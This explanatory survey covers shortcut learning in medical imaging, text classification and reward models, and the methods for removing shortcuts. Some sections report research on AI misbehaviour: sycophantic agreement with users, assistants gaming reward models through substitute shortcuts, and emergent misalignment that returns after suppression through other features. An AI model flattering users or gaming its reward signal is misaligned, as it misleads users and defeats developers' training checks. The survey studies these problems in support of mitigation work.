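In similar experiments on skin lesions, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained networks to recognize melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, while hiding the relevant information in stages. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline, then covered the outline with a box, and finally enlarged the box to cover about 70% of the image, which also hid the lesion's size. The 2020 study repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside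 the lesion with the average of the training images. The table gives the AUROC on one of the datasets, a set of 2,594 images from a larger public archive.

| What the researchers hid | Original background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| The lesion, but not its outline | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| The lesion and its outline | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| About 70% of the image | 0.71 | 0.60 |

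In an earlier study, 157 German dermatologists had an AUROC of 0.67 on 100 images from the same archive. The networks therefore scored higher without seeing the lesion than the dermatologists did when they could see it, although the test images differed. When the researchers gave a network entirely black images, its AUROC was 0.50, as expected.

The last column also shows a weakness of masking. Once a box hides the lesion and the background is the same in every image, little remains except the box's size and position. Lesion size is a real clue to melanoma, but the images had no common scale, and a lesion's position in the frame depends on the photographer. Developers who mask a region to exclude a shortcut should therefore use a mask whose shape and position do not depend on the image.

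The seven artifacts did not fully explain these results, because each correlated only modestly with the diagnosis. The networks may have combined several weak clues or used differences in equipment that people cannot see. Pen marks are one plausible clue, since doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they plan to remove. In a 2019 study that Bissoto and colleagues cite, Winkler and colleagues found that such marks affected a network's ability to recognize melanoma.

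Those experiments used small datasets and older networks, but recent studies have found similar problems. Sourget and colleagues tested 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. When they covered the lungs with a box and trained networks on the rest of the image, the networks detected pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the beam direction scored 0.60. Networks trained on complete images also did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they hid everything else. Some of the information outside the lungs may be legitimate, because fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart can be visible there.

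The results were different for photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, an eye disease, from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Removing everything except the disc raised the networks' AUROC from 0.68 to 0.78, while removing only the disc lowered it to 0.58. However, the researchers used outlines based on experts' drawings, which a clinic would not have for new patients. When they kept a rectangular box around the disc instead, the AUROC was 0.64, lower than with the complete photograph.

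Public collections of brain scans can contain a similar shortcut. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (Asare, 2026) compared six networks that classify scans as showing one of three types of tumor or no tumor. Almost all the scans without a tumor came from one source, so a network could learn to recognize the source instead of looking for a tumor. The networks were 94.5% to 95.6% accurate on test images from the same collection, and 77.6% to 95.0% accurate on scans from a separate dataset. Shortcuts are only one possible reason for the lower scores, because 36% of the original test images had a near-duplicate in the training data.

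The problem also occurs in agriculture. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) describes a model that identified plant diseases from only eight background pixels per photograph. It was right 49% of the time, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

### How removal can lower accuracy

Removing a shortcut can reduce accuracy when training data are limited, even if the shortcut adds no information. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies linear models with more features than training cases. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the usual training method tends to find the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Removing a feature changes which set it finds.

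Suppose every broken window, door or section of roof costs $200 to repair. A surveyor also gives each house a damage score, with 1 point for a broken window, 2 for a door and 5 for a section of roof. The score adds no information because the number of broken items determines the cost. The training data contain only one house, which has one broken window, a score of 1 and a repair cost of $200.

Without the score, the model learns that a window costs $200 and gives doors and roofs a weight of zero, because it has never seen a broken one. With the score, it can fit the data using smaller weights: $100 per window plus $100 per point. It then makes these predictions for houses with one broken item:

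| Broken item | True cost | Prediction without the score | Prediction with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Door | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Section of roof | $200 | $0 | $500 |

The score affects how the model extrapolates to damage absent from its training data. This extrapolation happens to be right for doors, so removing the score makes the predictions worse, but it is so far off for roofs that removing the score improves them.

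Removing one spurious feature can also increase the model's reliance on another. If a second surveyor's score also gave one point for a window, the model would divide the $200 equally among the window and the two scores, giving each a weight of about $67. Removing the second score would raise the weight on the first to $100.

Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature can raise or lower the error even when balancing has made the feature unrelated to the target in both the training and test data. The effect depends on how the reliable features vary in ways that the training data did not cover, which cannot be determined by counting how often the spurious feature occurs with each target value.

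Similar effects appeared in neural networks. In one experiment, a network learned to detect whether a person was wearing lipstick from 1,000 labeled photographs of celebrities, and it also received a label for earrings. Removing the earrings label lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy fell from 95% to 84% for people wearing both lipstick and earrings, but rose from 33% to 59% for people wearing only earrings. Keeping the earrings label and removing one for hair color instead lowered accuracy for people wearing only earrings from 37% to 33%.

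The one-point loss came with some protection. When the earrings label took whichever value was worse for each prediction, the network that used the label was right only 67% of the time, while the network without it stayed at 82.5%. But this test changed only the label. The earrings were still visible in the photographs, so the network without the label could have used them as a proxy.

More data reduces the problem. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. Khani and Liang also suggest using the full model to label many unlabeled cases, then training a model without the spurious feature on those labels as well. In the lipstick experiment, this raised overall accuracy from 82.5% to 83.2%, while accuracy for people wearing only earrings stayed at 59%.

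### Leaving the shortcut in and discouraging its use

Some methods leave the shortcut in the input and train the model not to rely on it. They are most useful when the shortcut overlaps with real signs of disease, as a chest drain does.

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels*, use an extra label that records whether each training image contains the shortcut. The model does not need this label at deployment. The method first weights the training cases so that the shortcut and the target are no longer associated:

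weight = P(target) × P(shortcut) / P(target and shortcut together)

In the example of four hospitals, 17.5% of all patients have COVID-19, but the share is 40% among those with a watermark and 10% among the rest. The formula gives each infected patient with a watermark a weight of 0.44 and each infected patient without one a weight of 1.75. With corresponding weights for uninfected patients, the infected share becomes 17.5% in both groups. The method also penalizes the model during training when its internal representation of an image depends on the shortcut.

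The weights can be calculated only if every combination of target and shortcut appears in the training data. They would not help with the early COVID-19 datasets in which all positive images came from one source and all negative images from another, because the missing combinations have no images to weight. Developers could still crop or mask the parts of the shortcut they can locate.

The original penalty handles one shortcut that is either present or absent. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) extends the method to several shortcuts of any type. Developers supply a list of labels that might matter. For detecting eye damage from diabetes, the list could include the type of camera and the patient's age, sex and medical history. The method keeps a label only if, after accounting for the other labels, the label is associated with the disease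 and the image contains information about the label. The second test also accounts for the disease itself, like the separate checks of infected and uninfected patients described above. Developers therefore need not know which labels are shortcuts, but the method cannot find a shortcut that nobody recorded. Its guarantee also assumes that the disease is equally common in every setting.

*Learning To Focus* (2026) uses an outline of the relevant anatomy instead of a label for the shortcut, and penalizes the model when it pays more attention to the background than to the anatomy. The model can still use some of the background, which may contain useful information. But the penalty does not discourage a model from using a drain that lies over the lung.

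Boland and colleagues use distillation, in which one network learns partly by imitating another. They train a "specialist teacher" on a small set of images, chosen by hand so that the shortcut does not indicate the disease. A student network then learns from the full, biased dataset while matching the teacher's predictions at its final and intermediate layers. In tests on chest X-rays, skin lesions and synthetic brain scans, the student was often about as accurate as a network trained on data without the shortcut. The full dataset needs no shortcut labels, but someone has to know enough about the shortcut to choose the teacher's images.

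| Method | What developers need | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The shortcut's column or its location in the image | Proxies remain, or useful information is lost |
| Makar and colleagues | A label for one known shortcut in every training case | Other shortcuts remain |
| Zheng and Makar | Labels for all likely shortcuts | Nobody recorded the shortcut |
| *Learning To Focus* | An outline of the relevant anatomy | The shortcut lies inside the outline |
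| Boland and colleagues | A small set of images in which the shortcut is uninformative | The people choosing the images overlook a shortcut |

Excluding data guarantees that the model cannot respond to it, whereas penalizing a shortcut may only reduce the model's reliance on it. Bissoto and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches on skin lesions. They made the links between the seven artifacts and melanoma strong in the training data and reversed them in the test data. A standard network had an AUROC of 0.45. Replacing the background with an average image raised it to 0.62, while training the network to ignore the artifacts raised it to only 0.51.

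The order was different on a separate collection of unmanipulated lesion images. The method that discouraged use of the artifacts had the highest AUROC, at 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the standard network and 0.71 with the average background. Replacing the background gave more protection when the artifacts became misleading, but it also removed the surrounding skin, which may have contained useful information. It could not remove hair, gel bubbles or rulers lying over the lesion.

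## Removing shortcuts from text and preference data

In text, a shortcut is rarely confined to a column that can be deleted or a fixed region that can be masked. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses a public collection of short biographies for the task of predicting whether a person is an attorney or a paralegal. In the training data, 973 of the 9,078 women in these two occupations are paralegals (11%), compared with 173 of the 13,237 men (1%). A model can therefore use gender to predict occupation, but its predictions will then be worse on data where the two are related differently.

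A biography reveals gender through pronouns, first names, titles such as "Mrs." and sometimes an email address. The topic can also be a proxy for gender. If the women attorneys in the collection practiced family law more often than the men, a mention of custody cases would still be evidence of gender after an editor changed every name and pronoun.

### Editing text when the model is used

Matton and colleagues correct a trained model's predictions when someone uses it, without changing the model. For each new biography, an editor writes one version about a man and one about a woman, keeping everything else the same. The model makes a prediction for each version, and the method takes a weighted average of the two.

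The method relies on this causal graph:

occupation → job-related content → biography ← gender

A dashed line also connects occupation and gender, because the two may be associated. Matton and colleagues assume that only this association changes between training and use, while the overall share of paralegals and the way people in each occupation describe their work stay the same. The graph has no arrow from gender to job-related content, which rules out the family law example. The method also requires someone to know in advance what the shortcut is and which values it can take.

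Under these assumptions, the model's prediction for an edited biography has a simple form:

odds of paralegal = odds from job-related content alone × P(gender | paralegal) / P(gender | attorney)

In one experiment, men made up 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals in the training data. Knowing that a biography is about a woman therefore multiplies the odds that she is a paralegal by 19, while knowing that it is about a man divides those odds by 19. If the job-related content alone implies an 80% chance that the person is a paralegal, the model predicts 99% for a woman and 17% for a man.

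A plain average of the two predictions is 58%, which is too low. The average still ranks biographies correctly, because stronger evidence in the job-related content raises both predictions. To recover the 80%, the method has to weight each version's prediction by how common that gender was among training biographies with the same job-related content, which here is 77% for the woman and 23% for the man.

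People who use someone else's model may not have its training data, so Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability the language model assigns to each edited text. They first use unlabeled cases to check whether changing the shortcut affects predictions much, whether one version nearly always receives most of the weight, and whether the weights vary with the job-related content as they should. If any check fails, the method uses equal weights.

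The researchers tested the method on six language models with between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters. The models did the occupation task and also judged whether solutions to math problems were correct. Each solution ended with a user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct." The researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on data in which the opinion or the gender strongly predicted the answer, then tested them on data in which that association was either reversed or unchanged. The table shows the average AUROC for models fine-tuned to predict only the answer.

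| Method | Math, reversed | Math, unchanged | Occupation, reversed | Occupation, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.077 | 0.964 | 0.378 | 0.992 |
| Averaging edited versions | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Balanced training data | 0.791 | 0.786 | 0.945 | 0.956 |

Without correction, the models ranked most wrong solutions above correct ones once the opinions became misleading. Averaging prevented this but lowered the AUROC from 0.964 to 0.676 when the opinions were as reliable as in training.

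The last row shows what developers could achieve by balancing the data before training so that the shortcut no longer indicated the answer. On math, this worked better than averaging, probably because a model that can rely on the user's opinion learns less about checking solutions, and later edits can't supply the missing skill. But when the researchers also trained the models to predict the words of the input, averaging did better, scoring 0.725 on the reversed math test compared with 0.688 for balanced data. Matton and colleagues suggest that the weights themselves contained information about which solutions were correct.

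Developers can also edit the text before training, either by including both versions of every biography or by removing all signs of gender, which is the closest equivalent to deleting a column. They only have to edit the text once, but they need labeled data and the ability to train the model. Averaging when the model is used requires neither, but every prediction requires a new edit and a separate run of the model for each value of the shortcut.

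Both approaches depend on the editor. For the math task, a simple rule replaced the opinion. For the biographies, one language model rewrote the text, another checked it, and automatic tests looked for remaining signs of gender. The reversed test needed 276 biographies of male paralegals, but only 48 were originally about men, so the language model rewrote the other 228. The averaging method used the same editor to change them back. Real biographies of male paralegals may differ in ways these edits do not reproduce, so the occupation results may be too optimistic.

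Matton and colleagues also tested the models without fine-tuning. On the reversed math test, the AUROC was only 0.113, so the models already tended to agree with the user. Averaging raised the AUROC to 0.609.

### How reward models learn shortcuts

This tendency to agree, called sycophancy, may come partly from how developers train AI assistants. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If the two answers have scores s₁ and s₂, the usual formula is

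P(rater chooses answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being chosen. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. If the reward model gives extra points for length, the assistant learns to write longer answers, whether or not they are better.

Whether such a feature is a shortcut depends on the prediction target. If raters everywhere like bulleted lists, the link between lists and raters' choices is conserved, and lists are a sound feature for predicting those choices. But developers usually want to predict how good an answer is, and lists are a shortcut for that target if raters prefer them even when they do not improve the answer.

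*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to include more of it. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models. The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred the list too.

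The training data may explain some of this. When only one answer in a training pair used a list, raters chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. When only one answer used jargon, they chose it only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models favored jargon much more than people did in the experiment.

To correct the reward models, the researchers looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature. They added the feature to the rejected answer, kept the original choice as the correct one, and trained the reward models on these new pairs. Their overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. For those two features, the reward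 models had not favored the altered answers more often than people did, so the new pairs made them favor those answers too rarely.

### Stating what a good answer depends on

Developers can state what makes an answer good instead of listing shortcuts. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called Crome. Their causal graph divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. They assume that an answer's true quality depends only on the question and the causal attributes.

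Crome creates two kinds of training pairs:

- **Pairs that differ in quality.** A language model lists the causal attributes that matter for the task, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The better version is labeled as the preferred answer.
- **Tied pairs.** Crome attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels them as equally good. Since neither answers the question, the reward model learns not to favor one for its length or style.

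The tied pairs matter because improving an answer can also change its spurious attributes. Making an explanation clearer may make it longer, so a reward model trained only on the rewritten answers could still learn to reward length. In the experiments, adding tied pairs improved the results.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs that each ranked correctly when using a language model with 9 billion parameters.

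| Method | Overall | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

With a different language model, Crome's overall advantage over RRM was smaller (83.2% versus 82.0%), and RRM did better on difficult chat.

A second benchmark, reWordBench, alters the text without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant material. Crome was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But its accuracy was still about 20% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, compared with 22% lower for RRM, so much of the sensitivity to wording remained.

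The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of 32 answers to the same question. GPT-4 rated Crome's pick better in 45% of cases and the standard model's pick better in 22%, and rated the rest as ties. This comparison is weaker evidence than the benchmarks because language models used as judges can have the same biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested such judges and found that they chose sycophantic answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time.

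Other researchers change the reward model's internal representation instead of the training pairs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a model that separates causal from non-causal information. This separation made its scores less sensitive to length and sycophancy.

### Suppressing concepts inside a model

Developers can also try to block a shortcut inside a language model while they train it. Suppose all the training answers are in French and recommend dangerous stunts, and the developers want the model to learn only to answer in French. Deleting the dangerous answers would leave no data. Training on them can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

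Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe a method for this problem called concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way and record how its internal activity changes. The activity at each point is a long list of numbers, so a change has a direction.
2. Find the main directions of change.
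3. Have a person or another language model read the passages that most strongly activate each direction, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again while removing those directions from its activity. For example, if the activity is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is the first coordinate, it becomes (0, 4).

The developers stop removing the directions once training is complete. They want the model to learn the task without using the unwanted concept.

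*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the original experiments reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two language models, but that people had to interpret each model's internal features separately. Riché and colleagues tested their own version in nine setups, using a language model to select the directions. Their version also found the directions differently, so it was not an exact replication. On average, other methods better balanced learning the wanted behavior with avoiding the unwanted one, though the differences were uncertain.

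The same idea can be applied to ordinary shortcuts. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) trained models to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 days. Such models can rely on templates, separators and standard phrases that reflect how a hospital writes its notes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. A single feature can then represent a shortcut that is spread through the text, much like a column in a table.

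A language model then labeled each feature as relevant to the task or as an artifact, and the researchers removed the artifacts during fine-tuning and at inference. This improved predictions over ordinary fine-tuning. But the test notes came from the same collection as the training notes, so the result does not show how the model would perform at another hospital. Judging whether a feature looks medically relevant also differs from judging whether its link to the target will last.

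The features to block can be selected automatically. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) looked for features that caused misaligned answers when strengthened in a normal model and reduced such answers when weakened in a misaligned one. It then penalized changes in those features during fine-tuning. At one setting, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93% and performance on the intended task by about 4%. With much longer training, the misalignment returned, apparently because the model had begun to produce it through other features.

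### When the shortcut carries meaning

Length is sometimes a legitimate sign of quality, because giving a thorough explanation takes more words than stating a date. Suppose raters choose the longer answer for 30% of simple questions and 80% of requests for a detailed explanation. If the comparisons are split evenly between the two kinds, the longer answer wins 55% of the time overall. Developers could balance the data so that the longer answer wins half the time for each kind, but the reward model would then lose a useful clue about which explanations are thorough.

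*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of reducing the influence of length also lowered overall accuracy. Errors more than doubled on questions where raters preferred the longer answer.

A better remedy is to judge length relative to the request. If the 30% and 80% figures hold wherever people use the assistant, a reward model that accounts for the kind of question can safely use length. Similarly, in the pneumonia example, recording intensive care allowed developers to keep asthma as a feature.

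*BiasReducer* (2026) takes this approach in its instructions to a language model that checks answers for faults. The instructions count an answer as too long only if it is "substantially longer than the request warrants," and count agreement with the user as a fault only if the user's view is wrong or unsupported. These definitions are more accurate than a word count but harder to apply. To decide whether agreement is sycophantic, the checker must determine whether the user is right, which may be the hardest part of judging the answer.

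### When people can use the model for anything

The developers of a general-purpose assistant cannot list all its deployment settings, because people may use it to grade homework, draft contracts or discuss an illness.

One alternative is to specify what may change instead of where people will use the model. Matton and colleagues allow the association between the user's opinion and the correct answer to take any form, so their method needs no list of schools or users. But it protects only against a shortcut that somebody has already identified, and it ignores opinions even when they are informative. An assistant that serves both math teachers and students would do better to consider who is speaking, if it can tell, because a teacher who says that a solution is wrong is probably right, while a student may be guessing.

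Developers can also specify which relationships stay the same. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the relationship between the question, the causal attributes and the quality of the answer would stay the same if the raters or the source of answers changed. This is more plausible for factual accuracy than for style. Technical terms may help a specialist and confuse a beginner, so the assumption holds only if it is clear from the question who is asking. Crome's benchmarks cover many kinds of question but can't establish that the relationship holds for every use.

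Testing has the same limitation. Riché and colleagues studied inoculation prompting, in which developers instruct a model to show an unwanted behavior during training and then drop the instruction, so that the model does not learn the behavior as its default. The behavior largely disappeared in ordinary tests but returned with some instructions that resembled the training instruction, including ones that told the model not to behave that way. A developer who had not thought to try those instructions would have concluded that the method worked.

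Reward models face a further difficulty because training the assistant changes the answers they score. If developers stop the reward model from favoring length, the assistant may find other ways to raise its score. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely replacements. Developers cannot identify every shortcut beforehand, so they need to keep checking the assistant's answers for new ones during training.

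## What experts can and cannot judge

Developers can identify some shortcuts without causal knowledge if they keep each training hospital's records separate and compare them. An association that already differs between two training hospitals is unlikely to be reliable at a third, and several methods use such comparisons in place of expert judgement. Bellamy and colleagues write that causal knowledge is "the only way" to tell shortcuts from reliable features. This is true for developers who pool the records of all their hospitals, because the pooled figures don't show which associations will last.

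### Comparing settings instead of asking experts

Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, tests every possible set of features to see whether the probability of the target given those features is the same in every training setting. It returns only the features that all the passing sets have in common.

In the earlier example, 15% of smokers and 1% of other patients have lung cancer. Suppose 10% of patients smoke at hospital 1 and 50% at hospital 2, and the records also show whether a doctor has ordered a scan. Both hospitals scan 90% of patients with cancer. Hospital 1 also scans 10% of patients without cancer, while hospital 2 scans 60%.

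| Features in the set | Patients compared | Chance of cancer at hospital 1 | Chance of cancer at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All patients | 2.4% | 8% |
| Smoking | Smokers | 15% | 15% |
| Scan | Scanned patients | 18% | 12% |
| Smoking and scan | Scanned smokers | 61% | 21% |

Only smoking passes, so the method keeps it and rejects the scan, without anyone having to explain the scanning policies.

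The result depends on which hospitals supplied the data. If hospital 2 had the same scanning policy as hospital 1, smoking and the scan together would also pass. Invariant causal prediction would still return only smoking, but a method that selects the most accurate passing set would keep the scan and could fail at a third hospital with a different scanning policy. If the first two hospitals also had the same share of smokers, every set would pass, including the empty one, and invariant causal prediction would return no features.

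With tests at the 5% level, the method has at least a 95% chance of returning only direct causes of the target. This guarantee assumes that the settings do not alter the target's mechanism and that no unrecorded variable confounds the features and the target. Because the method is designed to return only direct causes, it is a poor fit for diagnosis from images, where the best features, such as lung opacity, are effects of the disease.

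Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies a similar idea to neural networks. The network has to find an internal summary of the input for which the same final classifier is the best one in every setting. In the practical version, training minimizes

Σ (error in setting e + λ × slope(e)²)

The sum runs over the training settings, and λ controls the size of the penalty. The slope is how fast the error in a setting would change if someone multiplied all the model's scores by a number slightly above 1. A model that relied on the scan would have to compromise between the two hospitals. Rescaling its scores would then usually reduce the error at each hospital, so the penalty would be positive. Bellamy and colleagues mistakenly describe the method as minimizing the largest error in any setting, which is what group distributionally robust optimization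 does.

Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization would both fail on the original watermark example. In the invented figures for four hospitals, a patient with lung opacity has an 80% chance of COVID-19 at the first hospital and a 40% chance at the others, so opacity fails the invariance test. The watermark passes because patients with a watermarked image have a 40% chance at the only hospital that prints watermarks, and patients without one have a 10% chance at each of the other three. Invariant causal prediction would return only the watermark. Invariant risk minimization would keep it too, because a model that uses both features gives correct probabilities at all four hospitals. Both methods fail because prevalence differs between the hospitals for reasons that no feature other than the watermark records.

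A fifth training hospital with no watermark and a prevalence of 40% would expose the problem, because patients without a watermark would no longer have the same risk at every hospital. Comparing hospitals can reveal an unstable association only if it already fails somewhere in the training data. Bellamy and colleagues are right that developers need causal knowledge to find associations that will first fail at deployment.

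Tests on real records have been discouraging. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, treated three periods between 2008 and 2016 at one Boston hospital as separate settings. They trained networks on intensive care patients from those periods and tested them on patients from 2017 to 2019, predicting death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. The AUROC of a sepsis model trained only on 2008–2010 data fell by 0.09 by 2017–2019. But invariant risk minimization and four related methods did about as well as ordinary training on the same years, some slightly better and some slightly worse, and increasing their penalties did not help. Training on data from 2017–2019 raised the AUROC by up to 0.07. Three periods at one hospital are a small sample of settings, so the result may reflect the data as much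 as the methods.

A more recent system, *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026), learns a causal graph from the data and uses it only as guidance. It sorts features into direct causes of the target, indirect causes and everything else, then favors the causes when building new features. On shifted data, its loss of performance was up to four times smaller than that of a similar system without the graph. *CAFE* assumes that the data include all common causes and that the mechanisms stay the same. Experts on shortcuts are supposed to judge whether the second assumption holds. *CAFE* would also classify lung opacity as neither a direct nor an indirect cause, so it would not favor that feature.

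Comparisons between sites may be most useful for showing experts where to look. *A novel method for causal structure discovery from EHR data* describes causal graphs learned separately from the records of two health systems, Mayo Clinic and M Health Fairview. Of the 74 arrows found in at least one system, 60 appeared in both. An arrow from a fasting blood sugar test to a diabetes diagnosis appeared in every repetition of the analysis at Mayo and in none at Fairview, because Fairview relied on a different blood test. Several other differences came from local rules for diagnosis and treatment. The algorithm found the differences, but someone who knew the two systems had to explain them. Developers need that explanation to judge what will happen at a third system.

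### Shortcuts that experts cannot see

Experts can explain a feature only if they know it exists. Bellamy and colleagues concede that scanners from different manufacturers leave a "signature" on X-rays that the human eye cannot detect. They cite *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), a study of 23,602 hip X-rays. From the images alone, its models could predict the scanner with an AUROC of 1.00, the scanner's manufacturer with 0.98, and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with 0.79.

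The fracture model had an AUROC of 0.78. To find out how much of this came from the fracture itself, the researchers built test sets in which other variables no longer predicted who had a fracture. For example, if most fracture images came from one scanner, they chose fracture-free images mostly from that scanner too.

| How the researchers chose the fracture-free images | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
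| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The model did no better than guessing once the groups were matched on all the variables. But some of the information it lost was legitimate: the patient variables included recent falls, which cause fractures everywhere, so a drop after matching on them does not prove that the model used a shortcut. The final drop, from 0.67 to 0.52, is stronger evidence of a shortcut because that step added variables such as the scanner, department and order priority.

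Models for this task do not have to depend on such variables. When Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on another hip fracture model, by Gale and colleagues, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on. Badgeley's own network received images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have left little other information for it to use.

A radiographer could have identified the unreliable path by telling the developers that emergency patients go to a particular scanner. But the scanner, like the direction of the X-ray beam, affects the entire image, so developers cannot crop out its effects.

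Race is an even harder case, since radiologists generally believe they cannot see it on an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Obvious explanations did not account for this, since body mass index alone gave 0.55 and a model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only about 0.65.

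The researchers then degraded chest X-rays to find where the information was:

| Change to the X-rays | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Lower resolution, down to 160 by 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Covering the regions that saliency maps highlighted | 0.67 or higher |

The networks did better than chance even with images of 4 by 4 pixels. They still performed well when filtering out the coarse structure left no recognizable anatomy. Filtering out fine detail reduced their performance only when the image was badly degraded. In most cases, one ninth of the image was nearly as informative as the whole. No crop, mask or blur that left the X-ray useful for diagnosis would have removed the information.

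The result may not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race poorly, and even worse at another institution. Their limited success with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. A network that can recover race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Whether race would be a shortcut depends on why it is associated with the diagnosis in the training data, for example because some patients had less access to care. Experts can judge the reason for the association even if they cannot see race in the image, but in that case they cannot exclude race from the image.

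### How experts draw causal graphs

Features that people can name are easier for experts to judge, but experts still have to place them in a causal graph. Most evidence on how well people do this comes from medical studies that use graphs to choose which variables to adjust for when estimating the effect of a treatment or habit.

Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from four journals. For 70% of the graphs, the researchers who drew them gave no evidence for the arrows, and for only 15% did they report involving any experts. In 54% of cases, the analysis did not adjust for the variables that the graph implied it should, often because data were missing. Only three graphs showed a collider. Some of the others may have had no collider to show, but developers who overlook colliders will miss shortcuts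 like the asthma feature in the heart failure example.

The arrows that people leave out deserve the most attention. Ellison and Rhoma (2025), in *Directed acyclic graphs as conceptual and analytical tools*, explain that omitting an arrow asserts that the effect is exactly zero, while drawing one leaves its size open. *Assessing Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices towards Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, by Barnard-Mayers, Childs and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey of epidemiologists and medical researchers with 400 responses. Only half of respondents knew that omission is the stronger assumption, and those who had built graphs most often said the hard part was choosing which arrows to omit. About 60% of respondents used graphs at least sometimes, but only a fifth of those built them through a systematic literature review or expert consensus.

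Causal graphs also omit many arrows. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* reviewed 234 articles that used causal graphs, 144 of which published one. The typical graph had 12 variables and 46% of the possible arrows. Twelve variables form 66 pairs, so such a graph omits about 36 arrows, and each omission is a claim that neither variable directly affects the other. Only 37% of the graphs included any unobserved variable. Large graphs are also hard to read. Ellison and Rhoma describe a review of 144 published graphs in which the reviewers miscounted the variables or arrows in 39%.

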